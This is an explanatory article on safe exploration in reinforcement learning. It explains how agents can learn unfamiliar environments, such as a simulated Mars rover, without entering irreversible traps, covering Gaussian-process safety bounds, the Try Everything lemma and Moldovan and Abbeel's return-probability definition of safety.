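# Safe exploration that reduces uncertainty across a state space

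## What safe exploration is and the ideas it uses

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn about an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, without serious harm. The standard example is a Mars rover. Because of the radio delay, it can drive about 20 metres over ground whose exact shape is unknown before new instructions reach it. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) simulated a rover crossing a map of one-metre squares, where an attempt on a slope steeper than 30° fails and may damage the rover. The rover learns which slopes it can climb by driving to them and measuring the ground, so the data it needs most are in places it does not yet know to be safe.

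People explore safely by working outward from what they can already do. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter. The novice spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, then sets it down. After repeating this a few times, the novice goes slightly higher, but always stays low enough to land safely if the power is cut. Research on safe exploration tries to turn this approach into an explicit procedure and, where possible, to prove that the procedure works.

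### States, actions, rewards and safety

Most of this research uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* is the situation the system is in, described fully enough to predict what can happen next; for the rover, it is the square the rover stands on. The *state space* is the set of all states. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as driving one square north, and a *transition* is the resulting move to a next state. Transitions may involve chance, so the MDP assigns a probability to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state.

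In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without knowing the transitions and rewards, and must gather its own data to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that sees only a small part of its environment will know only about that part. But if it spends all its time exploring, it gives up reward it could have earned.

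Each state s also has a second number, the value of the *safety function* r(s), which is unknown and must not fall below a fixed threshold h. For the rover, r reflects the change in height on a move, and h marks the steepest climb allowed. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes safety constraints from ordinary design requirements because breaking a safety constraint can wreck the equipment or kill someone, rather than just waste a trial. Some problems allow a few failures, but often none are allowed.

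The agent also needs a *seed set*, a few states that it knows to be safe before it starts. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) observe in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that without a seed set, nothing would constrain the agent's first action.

### Model uncertainty and chance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome because it lacks knowledge or because the outcome is random. *Model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty, is what the agent does not yet know but could learn from data. The rest is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance in the system itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but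 they could look the word up in a dictionary, while nothing can settle the coin flip before the coin lands.

Uncertainty from limited knowledge and uncertainty from randomness often occur together. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin is nearly fair, the estimate of its bias has a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 flips and about 0.005 after 10,000, but the next flip is still just as unpredictable. Exploration is useful only for uncertainty that more data can reduce, so an agent that confuses the two kinds may keep returning to a noisy spot where it has nothing left to learn.

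The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than in the coin example. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that what counts as irreducible depends on the set-up. For example, if a rover that slips unpredictably gets a sensor for the type of sand, some of what looked like chance becomes predictable. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two-way split is too simple, because researchers have used each term for several different mathematical quantities. They instead define uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss an agent expects from acting as well as it can on its present beliefs, and divide it into a part that more data would remove and a part that would remain. This definition is helpful for safe exploration, where the decision is usually just whether to enter a given state.

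### How ordinary exploration works

The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally. Amin and colleagues note that this is slow and can repeat the same unsafe actions. More efficient methods steer the agent toward what it has not tried, usually by adding an *exploration bonus* to the reward. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes one standard bonus, a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. After four tries the bonus is half what it was after one, and after a hundred it is a tenth. The bonus follows a principle called "optimism in the face of uncertainty", in which the agent plans as if the most favorable model that still fits the data were true.

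R-max, which dates from 2001, applies the principle most directly (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). The agent keeps an entry for every pair of state and action, initially marked "unknown". In its model, an unknown entry gives the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state that keeps giving that reward. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Whenever it tries an unknown entry, it records the reward and the next state. Once it has enough records for an entry, it marks the entry "known", replaces the assumed reward and transition with the observed reward and transition frequencies, and computes a new policy.

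The proof rests on a neat dichotomy. A policy that is best in the optimistic model either earns close to the best achievable reward in reality, or has a good chance of running into an unknown entry, in which case the agent learns something. There are only finitely many entries, so the learning must come to an end. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent gets within 2ε of the best average reward, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε and 1/δ. (Here ε is the permitted error and δ the probability that the guarantee fails.)

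This also explains why such an agent spreads its visits over the whole state space. Once a region becomes known, its bonus disappears, and the most attractive plan leads to the next unknown region. The agent avoids a state only if even the highest possible reward there would not make the trip worthwhile. It therefore gives an untried drive over a ledge the highest possible value, and one try is not enough to change that. The proof requires at least (4NTR/ε)³ records per entry, where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R the highest reward and ε the error. For 100 states, a horizon of 10, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, that comes to 64 trillion. This is a worst-case figure and not practical advice, but even two drives over a ledge would be too many. The theory is mainly of interest where the agent can always recover from a mistake, and this assumption fails if there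 is a trap, which is a state the agent cannot leave.

### Judging a state before visiting it

R-max keeps a separate record for each state-action pair, so it learns nothing about a state by visiting its neighbor. An agent that can learn about a state only by entering it can never know beforehand that entering is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call it critical that an agent can learn about states and actions before trying them.

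Safe exploration requires an assumption about how states resemble one another. Turchetta and colleagues say it is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety function, because a function that may jump anywhere could drop below the safety threshold at the next step. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also say that when the dynamics are unknown, no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions.

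The simplest such assumption is a *Lipschitz bound*. It states that the safety function changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

Suppose the agent has established that r(s) is at least l(s). Then r(s′) is at least l(s) − L · d(s, s′), and if that bound is h or more, s′ is safe even if the agent has never visited it. The agent can mistake dangerous states for safe ones if L is too low, and it can certify very few new states if L is too high.

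A *Gaussian process* (GP) makes a richer assumption. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, and it expresses what the agent thinks the safety function might look like. The terrain itself need not be random. A *kernel* k(s, s′) says how strongly the values at two states go together, typically a lot for neighbours and hardly at all for distant states. Take a prior mean of zero and t noisy readings, collected in a list y. Let k(s) be the list of kernel values between s and each measured state, K the table of kernel values among the measured states, I the identity matrix and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. The updated ("posterior") mean and variance at any state s are then

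μₜ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value k(s, s), and the readings reduce it, most of all near where the agent took them. The variance does not depend on the readings' values, so for a given kernel the agent can calculate in advance how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty. The mean plus or minus some multiple of the standard deviation σₜ(s) gives the *confidence bounds*, a lower and an upper value that contain r(s) between them with a stated probability.

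For example, suppose squares lie in a row, one metre apart, with kernel k = exp(−d²/8) for a distance of d metres, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and a threshold h = −0.5. Before any measurement, every square has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an interval extending 2 standard deviations either side of the mean runs from −2 to 2. The agent then stands on a seed square and measures a value of 1.0.

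| Distance from the reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| 1 m | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 to 1.83 |
| 2 m | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 to 2.20 |
| 4 m | 0.13 | 0.99 | −1.85 to 2.12 |

The square one metre away now has a lower bound above −0.5, so the agent may enter it. The square at two metres does not qualify yet. If the agent moves one metre and reads 0.8 there, the interval at two metres shrinks to between −0.19 and 1.17, and that square qualifies too. A Lipschitz bound with L = 1 per metre, starting from the lower bound of 0.79 after the first reading, stays above −0.5 for up to 1.29 metres, so it also certifies only the nearer square after that reading. With L = 0.5 per metre, the distance would be 2.58 metres, enough to certify both squares.

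The computation a GP needs grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the data takes eight times the computation. Murali and colleagues instead estimate r(s) by a weighted average of the readings within a radius λ of s. Within that radius, r differs from r(s) by at most Lλ, so the error is at most Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate. On a finite grid, each new reading takes a fixed amount of work, however many came before. But the Lλ term does not shrink with more data. In their experiments L is 0.08 and λ is 1, so every interval extends at least 0.08 on either side of the estimate.

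### Heuristic schemes and provable ones

A *heuristic* scheme usually behaves well, but no theorem guarantees that it will. Some heuristics judge safety from the best estimate and ignore how uncertain that estimate is. Moldovan and Abbeel show that this is not enough to guarantee safety. In the table, for example, all four means lie above −0.5, so an agent that used only the mean would enter every square. Yet under the GP, the square at two metres has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the one at four metres about 26 per cent.

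A *provably safe* scheme comes with a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never enters an unsafe state". In the theorem of Turchetta and colleagues from 2016, δ covers the entire run and not each step separately. The assumptions are that the seed set is safe and connected, that r obeys the Lipschitz bound with the stated L, that the noise is bounded, and that r is smooth by the kernel's standard, with a known limit B on a number (its squared norm) that measures this. The theorem also fixes the multiple of the standard deviation. It is √βₜ, with

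βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

where γₜ is the most information that t readings could give about r.

These constants make the interval very wide. With B = 1, 100 readings, δ = 0.05 and γₜ = 5, it extends about 810 standard deviations each way, and a rover using it would hardly leave its seed set. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set βₜ to 2, which reduces this to 1.4 standard deviations. They also certify states directly from the GP's intervals, whereas the proved algorithm uses the Lipschitz bound. With βₜ = 2, a single lower bound has roughly an 8 per cent chance of being too high even if the GP is exactly right. The simulated rover stayed safe, but the theorem does not cover the version of the algorithm used in these experiments.

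Tighter bounds have since closed much of this gap. Vignola and colleagues use a multiple based on a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. For a single unknown function, it is B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), or about 5.2 with the same numbers. This is usable but still cautious. In the worked case, a multiple of 5 would certify no new square after the first reading.

Even so, the same 2026 paper contains both kinds of scheme. Its proof applies when a GP models the dynamics, and requires safety under a number of sampled models that can be very large, though the paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice. For high-dimensional control problems, the paper replaces the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and requires the policy to be safe under every network. The evidence for safety in that case is experimental, because the proof does not ensure that any of the networks is close to the true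 dynamics.

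## Why trying everything fails when mistakes are permanent

R-max tries every unknown action until it has enough records, and its proof assumes that the agent can recover from whatever happens. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that any error can be fixed later.

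### Ergodicity and resets

The usual way to rule out traps is to assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other state. In the strict usage, which Bartlett and Tewari (2012) follow in *REGAL*, an MDP is ergodic if this holds under every policy, and "communicating" if for each pair of states some policy leads from one to the other. Papers on safe exploration often use "ergodic" for the weaker condition, which is the one that matters here because an agent that can choose its policy needs only one policy that leads back.

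In a communicating MDP, the agent can always correct a poor decision by switching to a better policy. Yu and Heidt think few real systems are like this (*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, 2026). A robot that drives down a steep slope may be unable to climb back up, and a risky route may permanently damage its parts.

The assumption enters the guarantees as a number. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with a reference policy, which is usually the best one. A typical guarantee says that regret grows more slowly than time, so that the loss per step shrinks toward zero. For communicating MDPs, Bartlett and Tewari cite a 2009 bound that is, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

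D · S · √(A · T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. D is the *diameter*. To find it, take the expected travel time of the fastest route from each state to each other state, and pick the longest of these times. Because of the square root, running four times as long halves the bound on the loss per step. But no route leads out of a trap, so a single trap makes D infinite, and the bound then permits any loss at all.

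Later work relaxed the condition. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) gave an algorithm for MDPs with states that the agent can never reach, such as an arrangement of bricks in the video game Breakout that no sequence of shots can produce. But they still assume that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes the traps that matter for safety.

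The other standard device is the reset. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent learns over many fixed-length episodes, each with a fresh start. If a simulated rover drives off a ledge on the third step of a ten-step episode, it loses at most the reward of the remaining steps and then starts again undamaged. Some researchers have tried to do without routine resets. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) counts each reset against the agent, alongside regret, so that an agent cannot score well by sitting in a bad state that it cannot leave. Even there, someone has to reset the agent when it gets stuck, which nobody can do for a rover on Mars.

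### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show what happens without such assumptions. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. If the agent ignores an untried action, it might miss Heaven, but trying it might lead to Hell.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove a precise version of this claim using an agent that doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In world 1, action 1 leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and action 2 leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In world 2, the actions are swapped. If the agent takes action 1 with probability q, its expected long-run reward per step is q in world 1 and 1 − q in world 2, while the best policy earns 1 in both. The two losses, 1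 − q and q, add up to 1, so the agent loses at least half of the achievable reward in at least one world. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 loses exactly half in each world, and no policy has a better worst case.

More time does not help, because the agent faces the choice only once. By the time it learns which action was right, it can no longer use the information. If it could return to the starting state, a single try would be enough. Wang and Si show that learning becomes possible when all the worlds under consideration are "weakly communicating", meaning the agent can move freely among all states except those it will eventually leave for good whatever it does.

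### How a trapped agent can count as optimal

One response is to lower the standard and require only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) formalized this standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The *value* of a policy at a given moment is the expected future reward from following it, with near rewards counting more than distant ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of some class, the value of its policy approaches the highest value attainable from its current position. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between the two values, averaged over time, approaches zero.

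An example from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows the difference. One lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the agent pulls the worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It pulls that lever only 20 times in the first million steps, so the average gap goes to zero. But the bad pulls never stop, and each one loses a reward of 1, so this behavior meets only the weak standard.

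Both standards measure the agent against what is still possible. Suppose a rover falls into a crater where every action earns 0. The best attainable value and the rover's own value are now both 0, so there is no gap between them. Lattimore and Hutter themselves noted that an agent that deliberately walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal from then on.

Some definitions of regret have the same flaw. Plaut and colleagues note that these definitions compare the agent with the reference policy only in the states the agent visits, and ignore whether the reference policy would have led to better ones. In the crater, the reference policy also earns 0, so the regret per step is 0. Regret includes the loss from the fall only if it is measured across two separate runs from the same start. If the reference policy earns 1 per step on the plain above, it is 1,000 ahead of the agent after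 1,000 steps.

Even when regret is measured from the start, discounting distant rewards can make a trap attractive to a fully informed agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that the optimal discounted policy can have regret that grows in proportion to time. For example, suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. A route that gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then ends in a trap with reward 0 has a value of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A safe route that gives 0.5 forever has a value of 0.5. The agent takes the first route, and after 1,000 steps its total reward is 10 instead of 500.

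### The Try Everything lemma

The 2016 paper on Thompson sampling warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one of them contains hidden treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this warning into a theorem, which they revised in 2021. It has two premises:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every *computable* environment, that is, every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
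2. In the environment the agent is actually in, no course of action has a value that approaches 1. This is the *No Heaven Assumption*. The agent may receive the maximum reward again and again, but it cannot get nearly the maximum for the whole of the future it cares about.

The *Try Everything lemma* follows from these. If a recognizable kind of situation keeps coming up, then for any rule of behavior that a program could carry out and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that rule for that many steps from that situation infinitely often. For example, a rover controlled by such an agent that keeps arriving at a ledge will keep driving over it as long as the rover still works.

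The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the rover drives over the ledge three times without harm and never does it again, although it keeps returning to the spot. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth drive, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The rover never makes a fourth drive, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the imagined world, it could get a value of 1 each time it stands at the ledge by driving over it. By the No Heaven Assumption, its actual value does not approach 1, so a gap remains however long it runs. But the imagined world is computable, so the rover was assumed to become optimal there, which contradicts the remaining gap. The same argument rules out any other finite number of drives.

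The proof is nearly the same for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the situation has to recur in a fraction of the steps that doesn't shrink to zero.

### From trying everything to destruction

The theorem is that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Here an event is *accessible* if some recognizable situation keeps coming up from which a fixed course of action would cause the event with probability at least p. The number p must be above zero and must stay the same each time. By the lemma, the agent takes this course of action infinitely often. The chance that the event has still not happened after n separate trials is at most

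(1 − p)ⁿ

which goes to zero as n grows. Let the event be the destruction of the agent, and let each trial carry a 1% risk. The agent then has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trials and about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Making each trial ten times safer only postpones the outcome. At a risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving 500 trials is about 61%, but after 5,000 trials it is again about 0.7%.

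If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer bring about its own destruction. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which was never able to destroy itself. It does not suit every physical agent either. A rover behind a fence it cannot cross has lost access to the ledge, but this may be what its operators want.

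The definition also covers dangers that fade. If the first drive over the ledge carries a 1% risk, and each later drive carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk over infinitely many drives is below 2%. No fixed p applies, so the event counts as inaccessible, and the rover will probably survive. The theorem also puts no limit on how long destruction takes, so destruction that is certain in the limit could come long after the agent's useful life is over.

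Agents that meet the first premise exist, at least in theory. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, given a computable rule for discounting, but an agent that explores at random times can be. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later constructed one, called Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), for the case where the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore.

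The 2020 paper reports a test of Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents in a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Dispensers of positive reward were at least five moves from the start. Over 20 simulated runs, all three agents explored until they fell into traps, and they did worse than a guide that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. The test was small and the grid had many traps, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how quickly such agents would fail elsewhere.

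### How much depends on the premises

Lattimore and Hutter ask whether an agent can be optimal across the class of all computable environments because this class is sure to include the real world if the laws of physics are computable. Cohen and colleagues add that the real world is not a small MDP whose state the agent can fully observe, so a result about small MDPs might stop mattering as AI advances.

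But the class also includes worlds that nobody takes seriously, and the proof relies on them. In the imagined world above, the fourth drive over a ledge brings maximum reward forever, although the first three did not. The lemma does not apply to an agent that gives up on such possibilities. One author recalls suspecting as a child that he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it troubled him that he could not settle the question. A person who leaves it unsettled is not asymptotically optimal, but few would call that a defect.

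Exploration is still unsafe without the far-fetched worlds. In a finite MDP the transition probabilities never change, so an agent can stop trying an action once it has enough records. An R-max agent does stop, but only after driving over the ledge many times. The Heaven or Hell problem needs only two ordinary worlds with three states each. Simpler cases had already shown that recklessness can be fatal, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that even a very forgiving standard of success leads to recklessness.

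The No Heaven Assumption rules out the case where the agent can get nearly the maximum reward forever. In that case the imagined world is no better, so the contradiction disappears and the agent can stop exploring and still be optimal. In principle, a designer could arrange this by giving the full reward for any acceptable behavior, such as staying on ground known to be safe. But the agent would then have no reason to improve, and Cohen and colleagues describe giving it such a reward as basically freezing its policy. They also note that the existing asymptotically optimal agents would not take advantage of it, since their exploration rules make them try everything whether or not a Heaven is within reach.

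### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected value. It explores only when it expects to benefit from exploring. Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which such an agent stops exploring.

The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/4 to the reward being 1 from step 0, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later steps in decreasing amounts. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

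If the agent always plays safe, the value is 0.5. If it tries the other action once at step 0, there is a 25% chance that it finds a reward of 1 and keeps it, for a value of 1. Otherwise it gets 0 once and 0.5 from then on, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so trying is better than never trying. Now suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and still gets 0. This rules out every case in which the reward starts by step 100, and the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

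(1/103) × 1 + (102/103) × 0.45 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. Waiting does not change these probabilities, so the agent never tries again.

The agent gives up the chance, a little under 1% by its own estimate, that the other action will some day give a reward of 1. If the other action would do so, the agent gets half the reward it could, forever, and never finds out. So it is not asymptotically optimal, even in the weak sense.

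In this example, a failed try loses only one step's reward, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 9%. If a failed try destroyed the agent and left it with zero reward forever, the chance would have to be above 50%. This agent gives success a 25% chance at step 0, so it would never try. A Bayesian agent can therefore be cautious without a separate safety rule, provided that its prior and rewards represent the danger correctly.

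In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment. They showed that for any computable routine, there is a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. This "dogmatic prior" puts a large weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose that weight is 99% and the most an agent can achieve is a value of 1. While the agent follows the routine, it sees the same things it would see in a normal world, so the weight never falls. The expected value of deviating is at most about 0.01, so the agent keeps to the routine unless it expects even less from it. The routine may be harmful or merely useless, and the agent will not learn which.

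Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the suggestion. This can fix the dogmatism, but the Try Everything lemma again applies to an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal.

### Three kinds of assumption that make the problem solvable

No agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem without help, so any positive result must rest on an assumption that rules the problem out. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three kinds.

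The most common assumption is that errors are recoverable. It can take the form of ergodicity, resets, or definitions of regret that exclude past errors. The assumption is reasonable for a simulator or a board game, but it fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterward.

A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge. Some methods specify exactly which actions are unsafe, or supply a complete policy known to be safe. The algorithm of Yu and Heidt learns optimal policies in MDPs that contain traps, but it must be given the states each action can lead to in advance. A seed set together with a Lipschitz bound or a Gaussian process requires less prior knowledge, because the agent can work out which further states are safe. If it cannot certify any new state, it can stay where it is. The agent in the Heaven or Hell problem cannot stay, because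 both of its actions take it out of the starting state permanently.

The third kind is outside help. A mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven can solve the problem by answering one question. Cohen et al. and Plaut et al. have both proved guarantees for agents that ask a mentor less and less often.

These assumptions can also work together, as they do when people raise children. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Meanwhile, the child is supposed to learn enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

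## Safety as the ability to return

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel required the agent's policy to preserve its ability to return, instead of assuming that it always can. Their agent considers only policies that will probably leave it able to return home, and explores as well as it can with those.

### The definition

The agent starts in a *home state*. It has a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over all the MDPs it might be in. It follows an outbound policy until someone recalls it, for example because a helicopter is running low on fuel, and then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level ρ if there is a single return policy for which

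P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ ρ

This probability is an average over the MDPs in the belief, the chance events within each MDP, and the time of the recall. The user chooses ρ, and Moldovan and Abbeel do not require ρ = 1 because almost any physical system has a tiny chance of breaking through a run of bad luck. If one policy is sure to lead home from anywhere, every outbound policy is safe for any choice of ρ.

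To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the recall has the same small probability, κ, at every step. In their Mars experiment κ is 0.001, so the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. The assumption gives distant dangers less weight. A policy that is certain to drive into a crater at step 4,000 is safe at level 0.98, because the recall comes before then with probability 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.982. This weakness matters less in practice because the agent replans at every step. It would have to drop this plan after about 90 steps, when the probability of a recall before the crater would fall below 0.98.

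### Three simpler definitions that fail

The definition is more complicated than one might expect, and Moldovan and Abbeel justify it with counterexamples to three simpler ones.

Forbidding a fixed set of states and actions does not always work, because whether a state is safe can depend on the policy. In the counterexample, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other repeats a risky action until, with probability 1, it ends up in a state it cannot leave. The number of visits matters too. Suppose a rover has a 10% chance of sliding into a crater each time it drives along the rim. With ρ = 0.8, it may make the drive twice, because 0.9² is 0.81, but not three times, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. This objection applies only when actions have random outcomes. Turchetta and colleagues assume that each action has one known result,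 so they can work with sets of safe states.

Another definition requires only that a way home exist in each possible world. Suppose a rover can drive down into a basin with two gullies leading out. One leads home and the other ends in soft sand, but the rover doesn't know which is which and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Since a way home exists in both cases, this definition would allow the trip at any safety level, even though the rover gets home with probability only 1/2 whichever gully it picks. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, except that the rover can avoid it by staying out of the basin. Requiring a single return policy for all the worlds in the belief correctly allows the trip only at levels up to 0.5.

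Replacing the belief with a single average model can overstate the probability of return, because the average model treats uncertainty about the model as if it were chance. Suppose the rover can enter a ditch, and the climb out either always works or never works, with probability 1/2 each. Every attempt has the same result as the first, so the probability of escape is 1/2 however often the rover tries. In the average model, each attempt works independently with probability 1/2, so ten attempts would get the rover out with probability 0.999, and with unlimited attempts it would be sure to escape.

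*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* summarizes Moldovan and Abbeel's definition as requiring that the agent can reach each state it visits from any other state it visits. This is a fair summary, but it omits the probability ρ and the requirement for a single return policy. Without that requirement, the rover could enter the basin.

### Why an exact solution is out of reach

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is *NP-hard* in general to decide whether a policy safe at level ρ exists. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem could also be used to efficiently solve many other problems that have no known efficient general method.

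Their proof starts from one of these, 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes every clause true. A clause has three terms, as in "A or not-B or C". Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map. Each clause becomes a row of three squares, one for each term, and the agent can move on from a square only if its term is true. The agent does not know which variables are true, and gives all combinations the same probability. It travels from home to the far side of the map and waits there. To get back, it has to cross every row, so it has some chance of returning if and only if at least one combination makes every clause true. Anyone who could tell whether the agent has some chance of returning could therefore solve 3SAT.

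In this construction, the agent may stay where it is, which is always safe, so the hard part is checking whether a trip away from home is safe. With 20 variables and only one combination that works, the chance in question is about one in a million.

The difficulty comes from model uncertainty. In a workshop version from 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel note that the problem becomes tractable if the agent knows the transition probabilities, since a linear program can then solve it. (A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and standard software handles large ones.)

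Later work has studied the same difficulty in *multi-environment MDPs*, where the agent sees its state but not which of several environments it is in. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) considers whether one policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every environment. Deciding this is NP-complete if the policy may depend only on the current state, but PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder, if it may also use past events. A return policy with memory could get a rover home more often, but finding one may take more computation.

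In *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, Bordais and Raskin (2026) study a model that is closer to the 2012 belief, because the environment is drawn from a known prior distribution. They prove that the highest probability of success an agent can guarantee in the worst environment equals the highest it can achieve when it knows the prior and that prior is the least favorable one. Their algorithms use the fact that the agent's uncertainty about a fixed environment never grows on average. For the related problem of deciding whether the guaranteed probability is above or below a given value, within a margin, they reduce the memory needed from doubly exponential to exponential in general. This is a large theoretical improvement, but the method is still impractical for a map with thousands of squares.

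### A substitute that a computer can solve

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this hardness by replacing the true probability of return with a lower bound that is easy to compute. If the lower bound is at least ρ, the true probability is too. The agent rejects some safe policies because their lower bound is below ρ.

**The correction term.** The agent uses the average model after all, but subtracts a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. For action a in state s, the correction is

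c(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ in one MDP from the belief, p(s′) is the average of P(s′) over the belief, and E takes the average over the belief. The correction is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities, and negative otherwise.

This gives a lower bound because the correction adds up the worst-case errors from using p instead of P for one step. For each next state s′, the error is P(s′) − p(s′) times the chance of getting home from s′. That chance is between 0 and 1, so the error is at least P(s′) − p(s′) when this difference is negative, and at least zero when it is positive.

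If a move always works with probability w and otherwise never works, the correction is −2w(1 − w). For the ditch, w is 1/2 and the correction is −0.5 per attempt. The average model predicts an expected two attempts before the rover gets out, so the lower bound on the probability of getting out is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, while the true probability is 0.5. For a climb with w = 0.9, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.8. In both cases the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor in their experiments. In one small grid, a move was safe with probability 0.8, but their agent made it only when they set ρ to 0.6 or less.

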